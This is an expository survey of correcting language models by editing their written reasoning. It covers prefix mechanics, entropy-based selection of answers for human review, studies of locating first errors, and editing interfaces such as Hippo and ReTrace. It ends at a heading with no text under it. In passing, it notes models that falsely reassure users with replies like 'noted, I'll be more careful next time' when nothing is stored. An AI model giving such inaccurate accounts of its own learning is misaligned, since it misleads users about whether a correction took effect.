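# Correcting a language model by editing its reasoning, and how far the corrections carry

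## What it means to edit a model's reasoning

Many current language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. An editor corrects this reasoning by finding a wrong step and changing it, and the model then rewrites everything after that step. The editor doesn't change the final answer directly. If the method works, the corrected step leads the model to a better answer.

The editor can be a person, a program that applies fixed rules, or a second language model. The model being corrected processes the same edit the same way whoever made it. But a program or a second model makes different mistakes and writes different sentences than a person does, so a result with one kind of editor is only indirect evidence about another.

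### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A decoding rule picks one, the software adds it to the text, and the model computes again from the longer text. The text so far is called the *prefix*. It consists of the user's question, any instructions from the product's developer, and whatever the model has written since.

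Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, always takes the most probable token, so the same prefix should give the same continuation every time. Other rules draw tokens at random, with likelier ones coming up more often, so one question can produce a different text on each run. This is why Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample of it, such as the text a user reads on the screen.

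The probabilities come from the model's weights, the strengths of the connections in its network. Training sets them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses the word "inference" for the use of a model after training, and Lin stresses that the weights stay fixed during such use. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights and $x_{1:t}$ for the $t$ tokens of the prefix, the model computes

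$$P_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}).$$

Only the weights and the prefix appear in that expression. Anyone who wants different text from the model has to change one of them or sample again, which may not give a different result. Editing the reasoning changes the prefix.

### The chain of thought as working memory

The *chain of thought*, or chain, is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. People first got chains out of ordinary language models by prompting for them. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this training usually rewards the final answer and changes the chain only insofar as the chain helps the model reach a well-rewarded answer.

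Their paper also explains why a model's calculation can depend on a step it has written. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which run the computation for each token through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only by becoming a token, which the model then reads as part of the prefix. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text at some point. Korbak and colleagues call this use of the chain "working memory".

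The argument applies to long calculations. A model may be able to do a short one within its layers, and it can then reach an answer without using the line that appears to justify it. Korbak and colleagues themselves call chains of thought incomplete representations of the reasoning behind an answer. Editing a line the model does not use will change the text and perhaps nothing else, and an editor cannot tell which lines those are by reading alone.

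### One edit, worked through

*Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (Cai, Chang and Han, 2023) gives a small example. A model is calculating an amount of money in a word problem about eggs, and its chain of reasoning contains the line 2 × (16 − 3) = 25. A person changes 25 to 26, and the model finishes the problem with the corrected line in place.

Changing a number is one of three operations that Cai and colleagues, whose larger concern was when a person's time is worth spending, allowed their editors. They treated each sentence of the chain as a unit, and their other examples show what each operation is for:

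- *Modifying.* A chain adds 3 hundreds, 8 tens and 3 ones and gets 303. The editor changes the total to 383.
- *Deleting.* A question asks how many oranges a boy has. The chain correctly reaches 8, then subtracts the 9 sweets he bought later and ends at −1 oranges. The editor removes the subtraction.
- *Adding.* A park has 83 trees, 36 of them willows and the rest oaks, and the question is how many more oaks than willows there are. The chain finds 47 oaks and stops there, as if that were the difference. The editor adds the missing line, 47 − 36 = 11.

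A chain in which an editor has done any of these things at least once is an *edited chain*.

Suppose that just after the equals sign in the egg sum, the model gives 26 a probability of 0.9 and 25 a probability of 0.1, and on this run it samples 25. (These figures are invented, and each number counts as a single token for simplicity.) The model then conditions every later token on a prefix containing 25. If the question went on to ask for a week's takings, the natural next line would be 7 × 25 = 175, which is correct multiplication but uses the wrong number. Editing the 25 to 26 would make that line 7 × 26 = 182. The 25 is the *first error*, the earliest step that is wrong and makes later steps wrong, so correcting only the 175 would fix a consequence and leave the cause in place.

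Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026), in *Answer Engineering*, whose editor is a rule-driven program, write the principle out formally. Let $\tilde{x}_{i:j}$ be the new text that replaces tokens $i$ to $j$ of the prefix. The model's distribution over everything still to come is then

$$P_\theta(x_{t+1:T} \mid x_{1:i-1}, \tilde{x}_{i:j}, x_{j+1:t}),$$

which is exactly the distribution it would have if it had written the edited prefix itself. Nothing in the input marks the 26 as a person's work unless the editor adds such a mark. Nor does the old 25 survive out of sight. The software does keep a cache of intermediate results for the prefix, to save computing them again at every token, but after an edit it rebuilds that cache from the earliest changed token onward. No retraining is involved.

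The last term in the formula, $x_{j+1:t}$, is the text that already followed the edited span, and it stays in the prefix unless someone deletes it. If the chain had already reached 7 × 25 = 175 and a person changed only the first 25, the model would continue from a prefix that contradicts itself. This problem is common. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that faulty chains typically have a sound opening, a middle with clear errors, and a later part that the earlier mistakes have contaminated, though its plan may still be reasonable.

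After the edit, the model writes new reasoning and a new answer, which is called *regeneration*. *Resampling* also has the model write again from a chosen point, but without an edit. The researcher cuts the chain just before a step and lets the model continue from the same prefix, usually many times, to see how much its output varies by chance. In the egg sum, a model that resumes just after the equals sign will write 26 nine times in ten without any edit. A right answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit was needed. The fair comparison is between many regenerations with the edit and many resamples without it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a single chain is too little to support claims about what caused an answer, because it is only one of many the model could have written.

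The same paper distinguishes two kinds of replacement text. *On-policy text* is text the model could plausibly have written at that point. *Off-policy text* is text it would be unlikely to write there, such as a sentence written by a person or taken from a different context. If a person changes 25 to 26, the result is still on-policy under the probabilities supposed above, because the model was likely to write 26 anyway. If the person instead inserted "Careful, the doubling is off, please redo it", the text would be off-policy, because the model would hardly ever write that sentence in the middle of its own arithmetic.

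Under the formula, the model continues from an edited prefix just as it would if it had written the same prefix itself, but the continuation may not agree with the edit. Models sometimes negate earlier steps in their own chains or bring back ideas that someone has removed, and they can do both to an editor's step as well. When the text is off-policy, the model would seldom have reached the prefix unaided, so its usual behaviour is a poorer guide to what comes next.

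### Other ways to correct the same mistake

The person who spots 2 × (16 − 3) = 25 has several alternatives to editing it.

The simplest way to correct a model is to replace its wrong answer with the right one. This gives the reader a correct answer but leaves the faulty step in the reasoning. The person making the correction also has to work out the whole problem, which Cai and colleagues point out is often harder than checking a single step. The difference is trivial in a two-line sum, but if a forty-step chain goes wrong at step six, correcting the answer means redoing the remaining thirty-four steps by hand. If the person corrects step six instead, the model can redo the rest.

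Asking for a fresh answer takes the person almost no effort, but the model tries again without any information about its mistake. With the invented probabilities, a fresh answer would usually fix the egg sum. However, a model whose most probable token at that point was 25 would go wrong on most attempts, and on every attempt under greedy decoding.

Most users of chat products instead correct the model by replying with a message such as "2 × 13 is 26, not 25", which requires no access to the chain and no special software. The original chain, the wrong answer and the user's objection all stay in the prefix, so both the mistake and the correction can influence the model's next attempt. An edit that replaces the 25 and deletes the later text affected by it leaves no 25 in the prefix for the model to copy. Zhou and colleagues developed their editing method out of frustration with models that politely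 acknowledge an error and then make a similar one. They also object to the work of describing where an error is when the user could change it directly.

Changing a model's weights is a different kind of intervention. Developers do it routinely through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's judgements of the model's outputs into a reward signal. Cai and colleagues contrast their method with reinforcement learning from human feedback because their editors needed no access to the model's parameters. Narrower techniques, known as knowledge editing, alter what a model predicts about particular facts. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) works with models edited by MEMIT and other methods of this kind.

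Knowledge editing suits a case where the model consistently gives the wrong capital for some country. It is poorly suited to the egg sum, where (on the invented figures) the model already favours the right number but happened to sample the wrong one. Changing the weights also carries a risk that editing one chain does not. Lin notes that fine-tuning writes new regularities into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. A change that improves one answer can therefore alter answers to unrelated questions, in conversations the person making the correction never sees. A change to outputs that should have stayed the same is called a *side effect*.

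### How far a correction can travel

*Propagation* is the effect of a correction beyond the step that the editor changed. A correction can affect the rest of the same answer, later answers in the same conversation, or new tasks in new conversations. The mechanism is different for each, but people tend to say that a model "learns from" a correction without specifying which they mean.

An edit can affect the rest of the same answer without any further mechanism, because the edited step is part of the prefix for every later token. For the reasons already given, the model may still ignore the step or contradict it.

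Whether a correction affects later answers in the same conversation depends on what text the software sends to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model as a memory-less function, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next. A chat seems continuous because the software resends the earlier turns with each new message. So the corrected 26 can affect the next answer if the software sends the edited chain, or at least the answer that came from it. If it sends the original chain from its log, the prompt contains the uncorrected 25 again. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so an early correction may drop out in a long conversation.

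Even when the correction is still in the text, how much it helps depends on the follow-up question. If someone asks how much the eggs bring in over a month, the model can copy the corrected number and use it. The corrected line, 2 × 13 = 26, doesn't directly help with a new calculation such as 3 × (18 − 5). At best it serves as an example of careful working, and only a test can show whether one such example makes the next calculation more accurate.

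In a new conversation, the prefix contains nothing from the old one and the weights are unchanged, so the correction has no effect on $P_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})$. If a second user asks the egg question and the model reaches the same equals sign, it will again write 25 one time in ten, even if someone has made the same edit in a hundred separate conversations. Lin lists too much trust in apparent learning from chats among the common mistakes about these systems. A reply such as "noted, I'll be more careful next time" is not evidence that any system has stored the correction.

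A correction can reach new conversations only if something persists, either in a memory outside the model or in the weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a system of the first type, which keeps the weights frozen and accumulates experience in an external store. For each new task, the system retrieves a relevant entry, carries out the task with the unchanged model, and uses the feedback to revise the store. The retrieved text affects the answer by entering the prefix, as an edit does, so this method works only if the system finds the right entry at the right moment. To change the weights instead, developers can train the model on edited chains so that the corrected kind of step becomes more probable everywhere. They may also use conversation logs in later training, but that is their decision, and the edit itself doesn't cause it.

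Neither route determines what to store. A note that 2 × (16 − 3) is 26 will help with that calculation and almost no other. A note to recompute each product before using it could apply to thousands of calculations, but it could also make the model waste effort on the many it would have got right. The person who changed 25 to 26 supplied only the number, so someone or something else has to decide what general lesson, if any, to draw from the correction.

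## Choosing which answers a person should correct

A person has time to read only some of a model's reasoning chains, and many are already correct. So anyone correcting a model by hand first has to guess which answers are wrong. The Manual Correction System, the method the egg example comes from, bases this guess on whether the model gives the same answer when it tries a question several times.

### The four stages

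Cai and colleagues begin by having the model answer every question five times, with random sampling so that the answers can differ.

In the second stage, a program ranks the questions by how much their five answers disagree. The idea is that a model can go wrong in countless ways but has only a few ways of being right, so answers that scatter suggest an error. The score is the entropy of the answers,

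$$\mathrm{DE} = -\sum_{a} p_a \log p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of the samples that ended in answer $a$. Suppose three of the five egg chains end at \$26, one at \$25 and one at \$13. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the score is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.322 = 0.95$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Five identical answers score 0, because $\ln 1 = 0$. Five different answers score the maximum, $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. There are only seven ways to split five answers, so many questions tie.

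In the third stage, a person works through the top 40% of the ranked questions. Cai and colleagues chose this cut-off because accuracy levelled off between 20% and 40% on most datasets. For each question, the person reads only the chain to which the model gave the highest probability, and modifies, adds or deletes a step. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this took 45 seconds on average, compared with 77 seconds to correct the entire chain. In the fourth stage, the model gets the question again with the corrected reasoning and writes its final answer by greedy decoding.

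### Results on GPT-3

Cai and colleagues tested the system on a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, so the accuracy figures are now history. The comparisons between methods are still useful. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the twelve datasets:

| Dataset | One chain | Majority vote of five | Person edits top 40% | Edits plus vote | Person checks every chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
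| AddSub | 82.78 | 90.63 | 92.15 | 97.22 | 97.72 |
| GSM8K | 56.48 | 58.85 | 61.56 | 62.92 | 63.76 |
| SVAMP | 68.00 | 75.70 | 74.60 | 80.10 | 77.50 |
| ASDiv | 73.19 | 77.72 | 75.52 | 79.63 | 75.62 |
| Last letters | 49.20 | 54.40 | 75.40 | 78.40 | 93.80 |
| Coinflip | 81.40 | 93.20 | 81.40 | 93.20 | 81.40 |

The first four are maths word problems. In the other two, the model joins the last letters of words or tracks a coin as people flip it. The final column shows the most that editing one chain per question could achieve under the paper's rules.

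Ranking by entropy saved labour. On GSM8K, checking 40% of the questions gained 5.1 of the 7.3 points available from checking all of them, and on AddSub it gained 9.4 of 14.9. Checking a random 40% would have gained about 40% of the available points, so each check gained roughly 1.5 to 1.75 times as much as a random one.

Majority voting, which needs no person, beat the edited chains on SVAMP, ASDiv and Coinflip. On ASDiv and Coinflip it also beat a person who checked everything. Cai and colleagues sorted the model's errors by whether one of the three operations could fix them. On Coinflip, none of the 186 errors could be fixed that way, and on GSM8K, 84% could not. In these chains the model misread the question, used the wrong formula or followed a wrong plan throughout, and Cai and colleagues let editors change only a single step. A person could replace the whole plan, but they would then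 in effect be solving the problem themselves.

Voting helps with a misreading because another sample may be based on a correct reading of the question. It helps much less with calculation slips, which editing corrects well, so combining the two did best or tied for best among the practical methods. This difference also means that entropy alone isn't enough to choose which answers to edit. It estimates whether an answer is wrong but not whether an edit can fix it, so an editor could spend time on errors that editing won't correct.

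### The cost of a correction

The paper's cost model treats human labour and model calls as two goods that a company buys. With quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$, prices $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a budget $m$, the company can afford any mix for which $p_1x_1 + p_2x_2 \le m$. The value of a mix is $u = x_1^c x_2^d$, a standard textbook form called Cobb–Douglas, and the best affordable mix has

$$x_1^* = \frac{c}{c+d}\cdot\frac{m}{p_1}, \qquad x_2^* = \frac{d}{c+d}\cdot\frac{m}{p_2}.$$

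Cai and colleagues fitted the exponents to satisfaction ratings from five people and got 1.94 for human labour and 2.05 for the model.

They estimated costs for SingleEq, another set of maths problems. A person solving a problem alone took 60 seconds and cost \$0.125, at roughly the US minimum wage. One model call cost \$0.08. The system makes six calls per question, and 40% of questions also need a 30-second correction costing \$0.0625, so the average cost per question is $6 \times 0.08 + 0.4 \times 0.0625 = \$0.505$. The person working alone cost about a quarter as much and was slightly more accurate than the edited chains (93.20% against 92.51%). Adding the majority vote raised the system's accuracy to 94.09%. At those prices, the system's advantages over the person were less than one percentage point of accuracy and a shorter time per question, 16.8 seconds instead of 60.

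Nearly all of the \$0.505 went on model calls, so the comparison depends on their price. If calls cost a hundredth as much, the system would cost about \$0.03 a question, less than the person alone.

The fitted formula is harder to defend. By its calculation, 49% of any budget should go to people, whatever the prices, but the system spent 5%. It also assigns zero value to any plan that uses only a person or only the model, although the same five raters scored such plans at 86.4 and 81.6.

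The calculation treats a wrong answer only as a lower satisfaction score, which is reasonable for a school maths problem but not for a drug dose. It assumes every correction takes 30 seconds, though questions that the model answers inconsistently are probably harder than average. It also includes no penalty for waiting until a person is free, or for an edit that turns a right answer into a wrong one.

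### Errors on which every sample agrees

A question with five identical wrong answers scores zero, the same as a question with five identical right ones. How much this matters depends on the dataset. On GSM8K, the model was unanimous on 256 of 1,319 questions and right on 93.36% of them, so only about 17 errors scored zero. On StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions, it was unanimous on 1,502 of 2,280 and right on just 66.31%, so about 506 errors scored zero, more than half of the model's total. A few of these would still reach a person, because only 34% of the questions showed any disagreement and the 40% quota would have to include some unanimous ones, but the score can't be used to choose among them.

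Later work found the same weakness in newer models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question. Agreement among samples predicted a correct majority answer in every setting, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The samples came from students' coursework with no record of the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a recorded version. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than a smaller model's did, but were no more accurate.

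These are not reasoning models, and training a model to reason at length could make agreement either more or less informative. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of competition maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the share of questions on which they got fewer than half their samples right fell by a factor of 2.7.

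Disagreement still predicts error. Across eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Althoubi found that entropy over eight sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result can't be compared directly with Ding's, though it looks much better, because the two measures are on different scales. Multiple-choice questions are also a hard case for any such score, because a lucky guess looks the same as knowledge. For one of Althoubi's models, the AUROC was only 0.605 on GPQA Diamond.

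A method for detecting errors can also score well on average while missing the errors that a model repeats in every sample. Althoubi cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2025), who drew fifteen samples per question and separated these repeated errors from the rest. Entropy computed over answers grouped by meaning scored 0.88 on the inconsistent errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones. A score below chance makes sense here because a repeated error has almost no entropy, while many correct answers have some.

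There is little evidence on the newest commercial models. Ding's only check outside the GPT-4.1 family was an exploratory test of three Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, which found similar overconfidence. The available evidence supports sending answers to a person when there is disagreement, but not skipping the rest. An editor could also check some unanimous answers picked at random. By Cai and colleagues' figures, about one in three of those would be wrong on StrategyQA and one in fifteen on GSM8K.

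Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tried to do better than picking answers at random. They used medical exam questions and mainly an 8-billion-parameter model, which gave eight identical answers on 746 questions and was wrong on 100 of them. Their program compares the reasons given for the identical answers, on the theory that a shared misconception produces eight different justifications. It then searches for evidence against the answer and prompts the model again. When challenged this way, the model abandoned 14.0–26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers and 3.3–5.5% of its right ones, depending on the dataset. When the program used both the comparison and the challenge to decide which unanimous answers to release, it released 55% of them. Of those, 9.0% were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all the unanimous answers. At those rates, about 330 of the 746 answers would go to a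 clinician, and about 60 of those would be wrong.

### Signals from a single chain

Sampling five or eight chains multiplies the computation for every question, so researchers have looked for warning signs within one chain. The simplest is its length. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, sent a question to a human expert whenever the model's chain exceeded a set number of tokens. On 500 hard maths problems, handing over the longest 7.5% cut Qwen3-235B's error rate on the remainder from about 3% to 1%. DeepSeek R1 improved too, but OpenAI's o3 did not. The 3% is only about fourteen errors, and the expert was hypothetical, assumed to answer instantly and never make a mistake. The length cutoff also needs resetting for each kind of question. In Althoubi's tests, length worked well on open-ended maths, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.97, and much less well on multiple choice, with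 AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.80.

Other methods use the model's probabilities while it writes. Entropy here means the spread of probability over the next token, not the spread of finished answers. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) cites several studies in which chains were more likely to end correctly if this entropy fell along the way. That could let a system call for help before the model has finished. But the signal is weak for judging individual steps. For agents that browse the web, *ExpSeek* (2026) reports 0.62 for intermediate steps and 0.72 for answer steps, on the same scale as AUROC. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that high entropy can mean confusion or useful exploration, and low entropy can mean justified confidence or early commitment to a wrong path. In the egg sum, a model that gave 25 a probability of 0.99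 would make its mistake with very low entropy.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes how a system could act on such signals. The model keeps a running estimate of its chance of success and hands the task over once the expected benefit of doing so outweighs the drawbacks. The helper in that design is a stronger model, but a system could use the same rule to call a person. The rule works only if the estimate is accurate, and the paper leaves open whether current models' signals are good enough for that.

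### Letting the model ask

A model could also decide for itself when it needs a person, but current models do this badly. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed, blurred or contradicted a few necessary facts in each of a set of coding and database tasks. Given all the facts, leading models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to notice the gaps and ask, they solved 4–24%. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that every model it tested stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging whether someone should ask. A model's own account of when it would consult a person may therefore be a poor guide to when it does.

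In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to pause while reasoning and ask the user a question. To make training examples, they took reasoning chains written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1, found the steps whose tokens had the lowest average probability, and had a third model insert a question and a reply there. Training on these examples alone lowered accuracy on a conversational maths test from 15.2% to 9.7%. A second round of training, which rewarded helpful questions only when the final answer was correct, raised accuracy to 32.7%. Training with the same reward but no user to question reached 20.8%, so the replies added about twelve percentage points.

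In both the benchmark and the training experiment, another language model played the role of the person. The questions also concerned missing facts or unclear wishes, which a model can in principle notice. But a model that makes an arithmetic mistake, such as writing 2 × (16 − 3) = 25, has all the facts it needs and no obvious reason to ask.

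## Finding the wrong step and writing the correction

After picking an answer to check, a person has to find where its reasoning went wrong and decide what to write there instead. Editors usually stop at the first error, because later steps may be wrong only because they build on it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, gave their annotators this rule when they built BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 reasoning chains from Google's PaLM 2 model. Labels for steps after the first mistake are ambiguous, so two careful people could mark the egg sum's 7 × 25 = 175 differently.

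Knowing where a model's reasoning first goes wrong helps even if nobody supplies the correction. Tyen and colleagues cut each chain of reasoning just before its first mistake, had PaLM 2 write a different step there with no hint about the right one, and let it continue to an answer. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the cut came at a random step.

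The first mistake isn't always what made the answer wrong, though. In one chain from the dataset, the model sorts four words alphabetically. Its fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", but the final list has the word in its proper place. On a logical deduction task, annotators found a mistake in at least 39 of the 45 chains that had reached the right answer. So an editor who finds a wrong step should also check whether any later step depends on it.

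Finding the wrong step is much harder in the chains that reasoning models write. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averages over 15,000 tokens on maths questions. A model may also drop one approach and start another, and a mistake in the abandoned attempt needs no correction. Much of the text is the model rechecking its work. In two chains from the paper, checks and refinements made up 65% of the steps for an easy school maths problem and 88% for a reading question.

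In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users after showing them a faulty reasoning chain. Four complained that they couldn't trace conclusions back to premises. To find errors, one user started by asking whether the plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling.

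### How accurately people find the error

People agree almost completely on which step is wrong when chains are short and clear-cut. In four of the five BIG-Bench Mistake tasks, at least three annotators without special expertise labelled each chain; a program labelled most of the chains in the fifth. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.979 and 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But these chains averaged only 5 to 12 steps, and Tyen and colleagues had picked tasks in which mistakes would be unambiguous.

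Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. On the arithmetic task, 255 chains ended in a wrong answer, but the annotators marked a mistake in only 238 chains, so at least 17 chains with wrong answers had no marked mistake. Some of these answers may have been counted as wrong only because they had to match exactly, but the annotators may have missed mistakes in other chains.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, measured how often people find planted errors in solutions to school maths problems. They gave 125 US undergraduates ten solutions each, with four to seven steps per solution. Nine of the ten contained a mistake, such as a wrong operator, a missing step or a bad unit conversion. Students who read plain text identified the wrong step 66.1% of the time. Students who saw the same reasoning as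 a diagram of linked quantities did so 85.2% of the time, and those who used either of two other interactive layouts did so about 80% of the time.

The study also recorded whether students correctly judged each solution right or wrong, but this measure is less informative. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the best group's 85.6%. Each student also saw only one sound solution, so the results are of little use for estimating how often people would "correct" a step that was fine.

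Students took about a minute per solution, 64.7 seconds with plain text and 57.9 with the diagram, and the difference was not significant in pairwise tests. (The paper gives an identical overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying slip. The pairwise results do differ.)

Undergraduates reading plain text with no time limit failed to locate about a third of the errors in chains of at most seven steps. People would probably do no better on chains of a hundred steps. Neither study compared experts with novices on the same chains, so we can't tell from them how much expertise would help.

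### Help from a model

A second model could suggest where to look for the mistake. Early results were discouraging, but in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the BIG-Bench Mistake test with newer models, which scored much higher. The table gives the percentage of chains for which a model named the exact first mistake, or correctly said there was none. The two GPT-4 columns use Tyen and colleagues' prompts.

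| Task | Average steps | GPT-4, whole chain at once | GPT-4, best of three prompting methods | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 91.0 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 5.4 | 62.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 40.7 | 67.7 | 82.7 |
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 35.0 | 44.3 | 64.3 |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 17.1 | 44.3 | 88.7 |

Von Recum and colleagues compare o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with GPT-4's whole-chain scores, which range from 17.1% to 62.3%. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because GPT-4 did almost as well as o3 at tracking objects when Tyen and colleagues had it reason about each step separately. But the same method lowered GPT-4's score on logical deduction to 10.3%, and no method helped with arithmetic.

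Training a model to reason seems to help with some tasks. Von Recum and colleagues tested two versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The reasoning version scored 50.8% on word sorting, while the other scored 2.8%. The two performed equally on arithmetic.

Checking each step separately is more likely to produce a false alarm as the chain gets longer. Tyen and colleagues found that models wrongly reported mistakes in sound chains much more often this way than when they judged the whole chain at once. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 1% of sound steps (an invented figure). In a chain of 100 sound steps, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. Because the editor is looking for the first error, an early false alarm hides the real mistake later in the chain.

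To test how accurate a locator needs to be, Tyen and colleagues simulated locators of varying accuracy and restarted PaLM 2 from the step each one identified. On most tasks, the percentage of wrong answers corrected exceeded the percentage of right answers made wrong once the locator was about 60–70% accurate. By that standard, o3 is accurate enough on four of the tasks and borderline on word sorting.

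But these percentages are shares of two different groups, so the overall effect depends on how many answers were right to begin with. For the object-tracking task, Tyen and colleagues calculated that restarting from every marked mistake would lower a model's accuracy from 99% to 92.8%, even if all the marks were in the right place.

A model like o3 could help an annotator by suggesting where to start reading, but a person should confirm the mistake before changing anything. Stronger models released since o3 may do better, but the dataset has been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on it. Its chains are also far shorter than those of a reasoning model. The scores are for models working alone, and neither paper tested whether a person would catch a bad suggestion or be misled by it.

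ReasonDiag, built by Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, gives the annotator evidence along with each suggestion. A language model splits the chain into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one depends on. The system then checks factual claims by web search and translates inferences into formulas for a logic solver. In their example, the chain calculates the number of years between the launch of the Hubble telescope and 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 and then computes 2025 − 1992. The subtraction follows from the first step, so only the launch year needs correcting, to 1990.

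When web sources conflict or the search finds nothing, ReasonDiag flags the claim anyway and lets the user dismiss the warning. This catches more errors but gives the user more to check. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues conclude from interviews with 16 people that the system helps users find faulty steps and their causes. They designed it for diagnosis, and it doesn't make corrections.

### Interfaces for reading and editing

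Hippo, a prototype from *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), lets users edit a model's reasoning. It shows the reasoning as a tree of topics that grows as the user watches. DeepSeek-R1 produces the reasoning, and GPT-4o splits it into nodes that the user can rewrite, delete, regenerate or extend. GPT-4o also flags places where the reasoning relies on a guess about the user, such as their travel budget, and the tree pauses there until the user answers or skips a question about it. The software then replaces the original reasoning with the edited version, which the model uses to write its final response.

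Sixteen people tried both Hippo and a plain-text version that they could also edit. They worked on two dilemmas, whether to take over the finances of parents in cognitive decline and whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. On seven-point scales, they rated Hippo higher for control over the reasoning (5.75 against 4.19), for making sense of it (6.44 against 5.19) and for awareness of its assumptions (6.25 against 4.69). They also felt more confident about their decision with Hippo, though this difference was only just significant. Satisfaction with the final response and willingness to use the system in future did not differ significantly.

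These are all self-ratings. The dilemmas had no right answers, so there were no corrected errors to count, and Pang and colleagues state that they don't claim user feedback made the outputs more accurate.

All participants responded to Hippo's flagged questions, but they rarely changed anything without being asked. In the plain-text version, only four typed in experiences or opinions of their own. One participant explained, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." But when an early prototype stopped at every node for confirmation, users soon lost patience. Even with the final version, one participant said that a model that had to check with him so often couldn't be very good.

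ReTrace, from Felder and colleagues, lets users read a model's reasoning but not edit it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorts the steps of a DeepSeek-R1 reasoning chain into phases, such as defining the problem or checking the solution, and summarises each phase. Users see the phases as expandable blocks or a timeline, and can click through to the original text. Eighteen people used both displays and the raw text, on one maths problem, one reading question and one logic puzzle.

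| Measure (median unless stated) | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participant's summary of the model's strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ease of the task (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Participants who found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Participants who judged the final answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

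The displays made chains easier to follow, but completion times did not differ significantly. Participants also estimated the share of steps spent on checking far more accurately with the displays, but the displays showed that share on screen. Nobody had to find a wrong step, and the problems were so easy that almost everyone judged the answers correctly in every condition. The results therefore can't show whether ReTrace would help an editor locate errors. Its summaries could even make errors harder to find if the summarising model paraphrased a faulty step as though it were sound.

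*Co-CoT* (Yoo, 2025) needs only a prompt, not special software. The prompt instructs the model to number its steps and offer the user a chance to change any of them. If the user replies "Replace Step 3 with…", the model is supposed to rewrite only the later steps that depend on the change, then offer another chance to edit before giving a final answer. This would save the user from tracking those dependencies by hand, but the same model that made the mistake has to identify which steps depend on it. Yoo illustrates the method with one conversation about fair treatment of minority dialects, but did not run a user study or measure accuracy or time.

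### Written feedback on different chain formats

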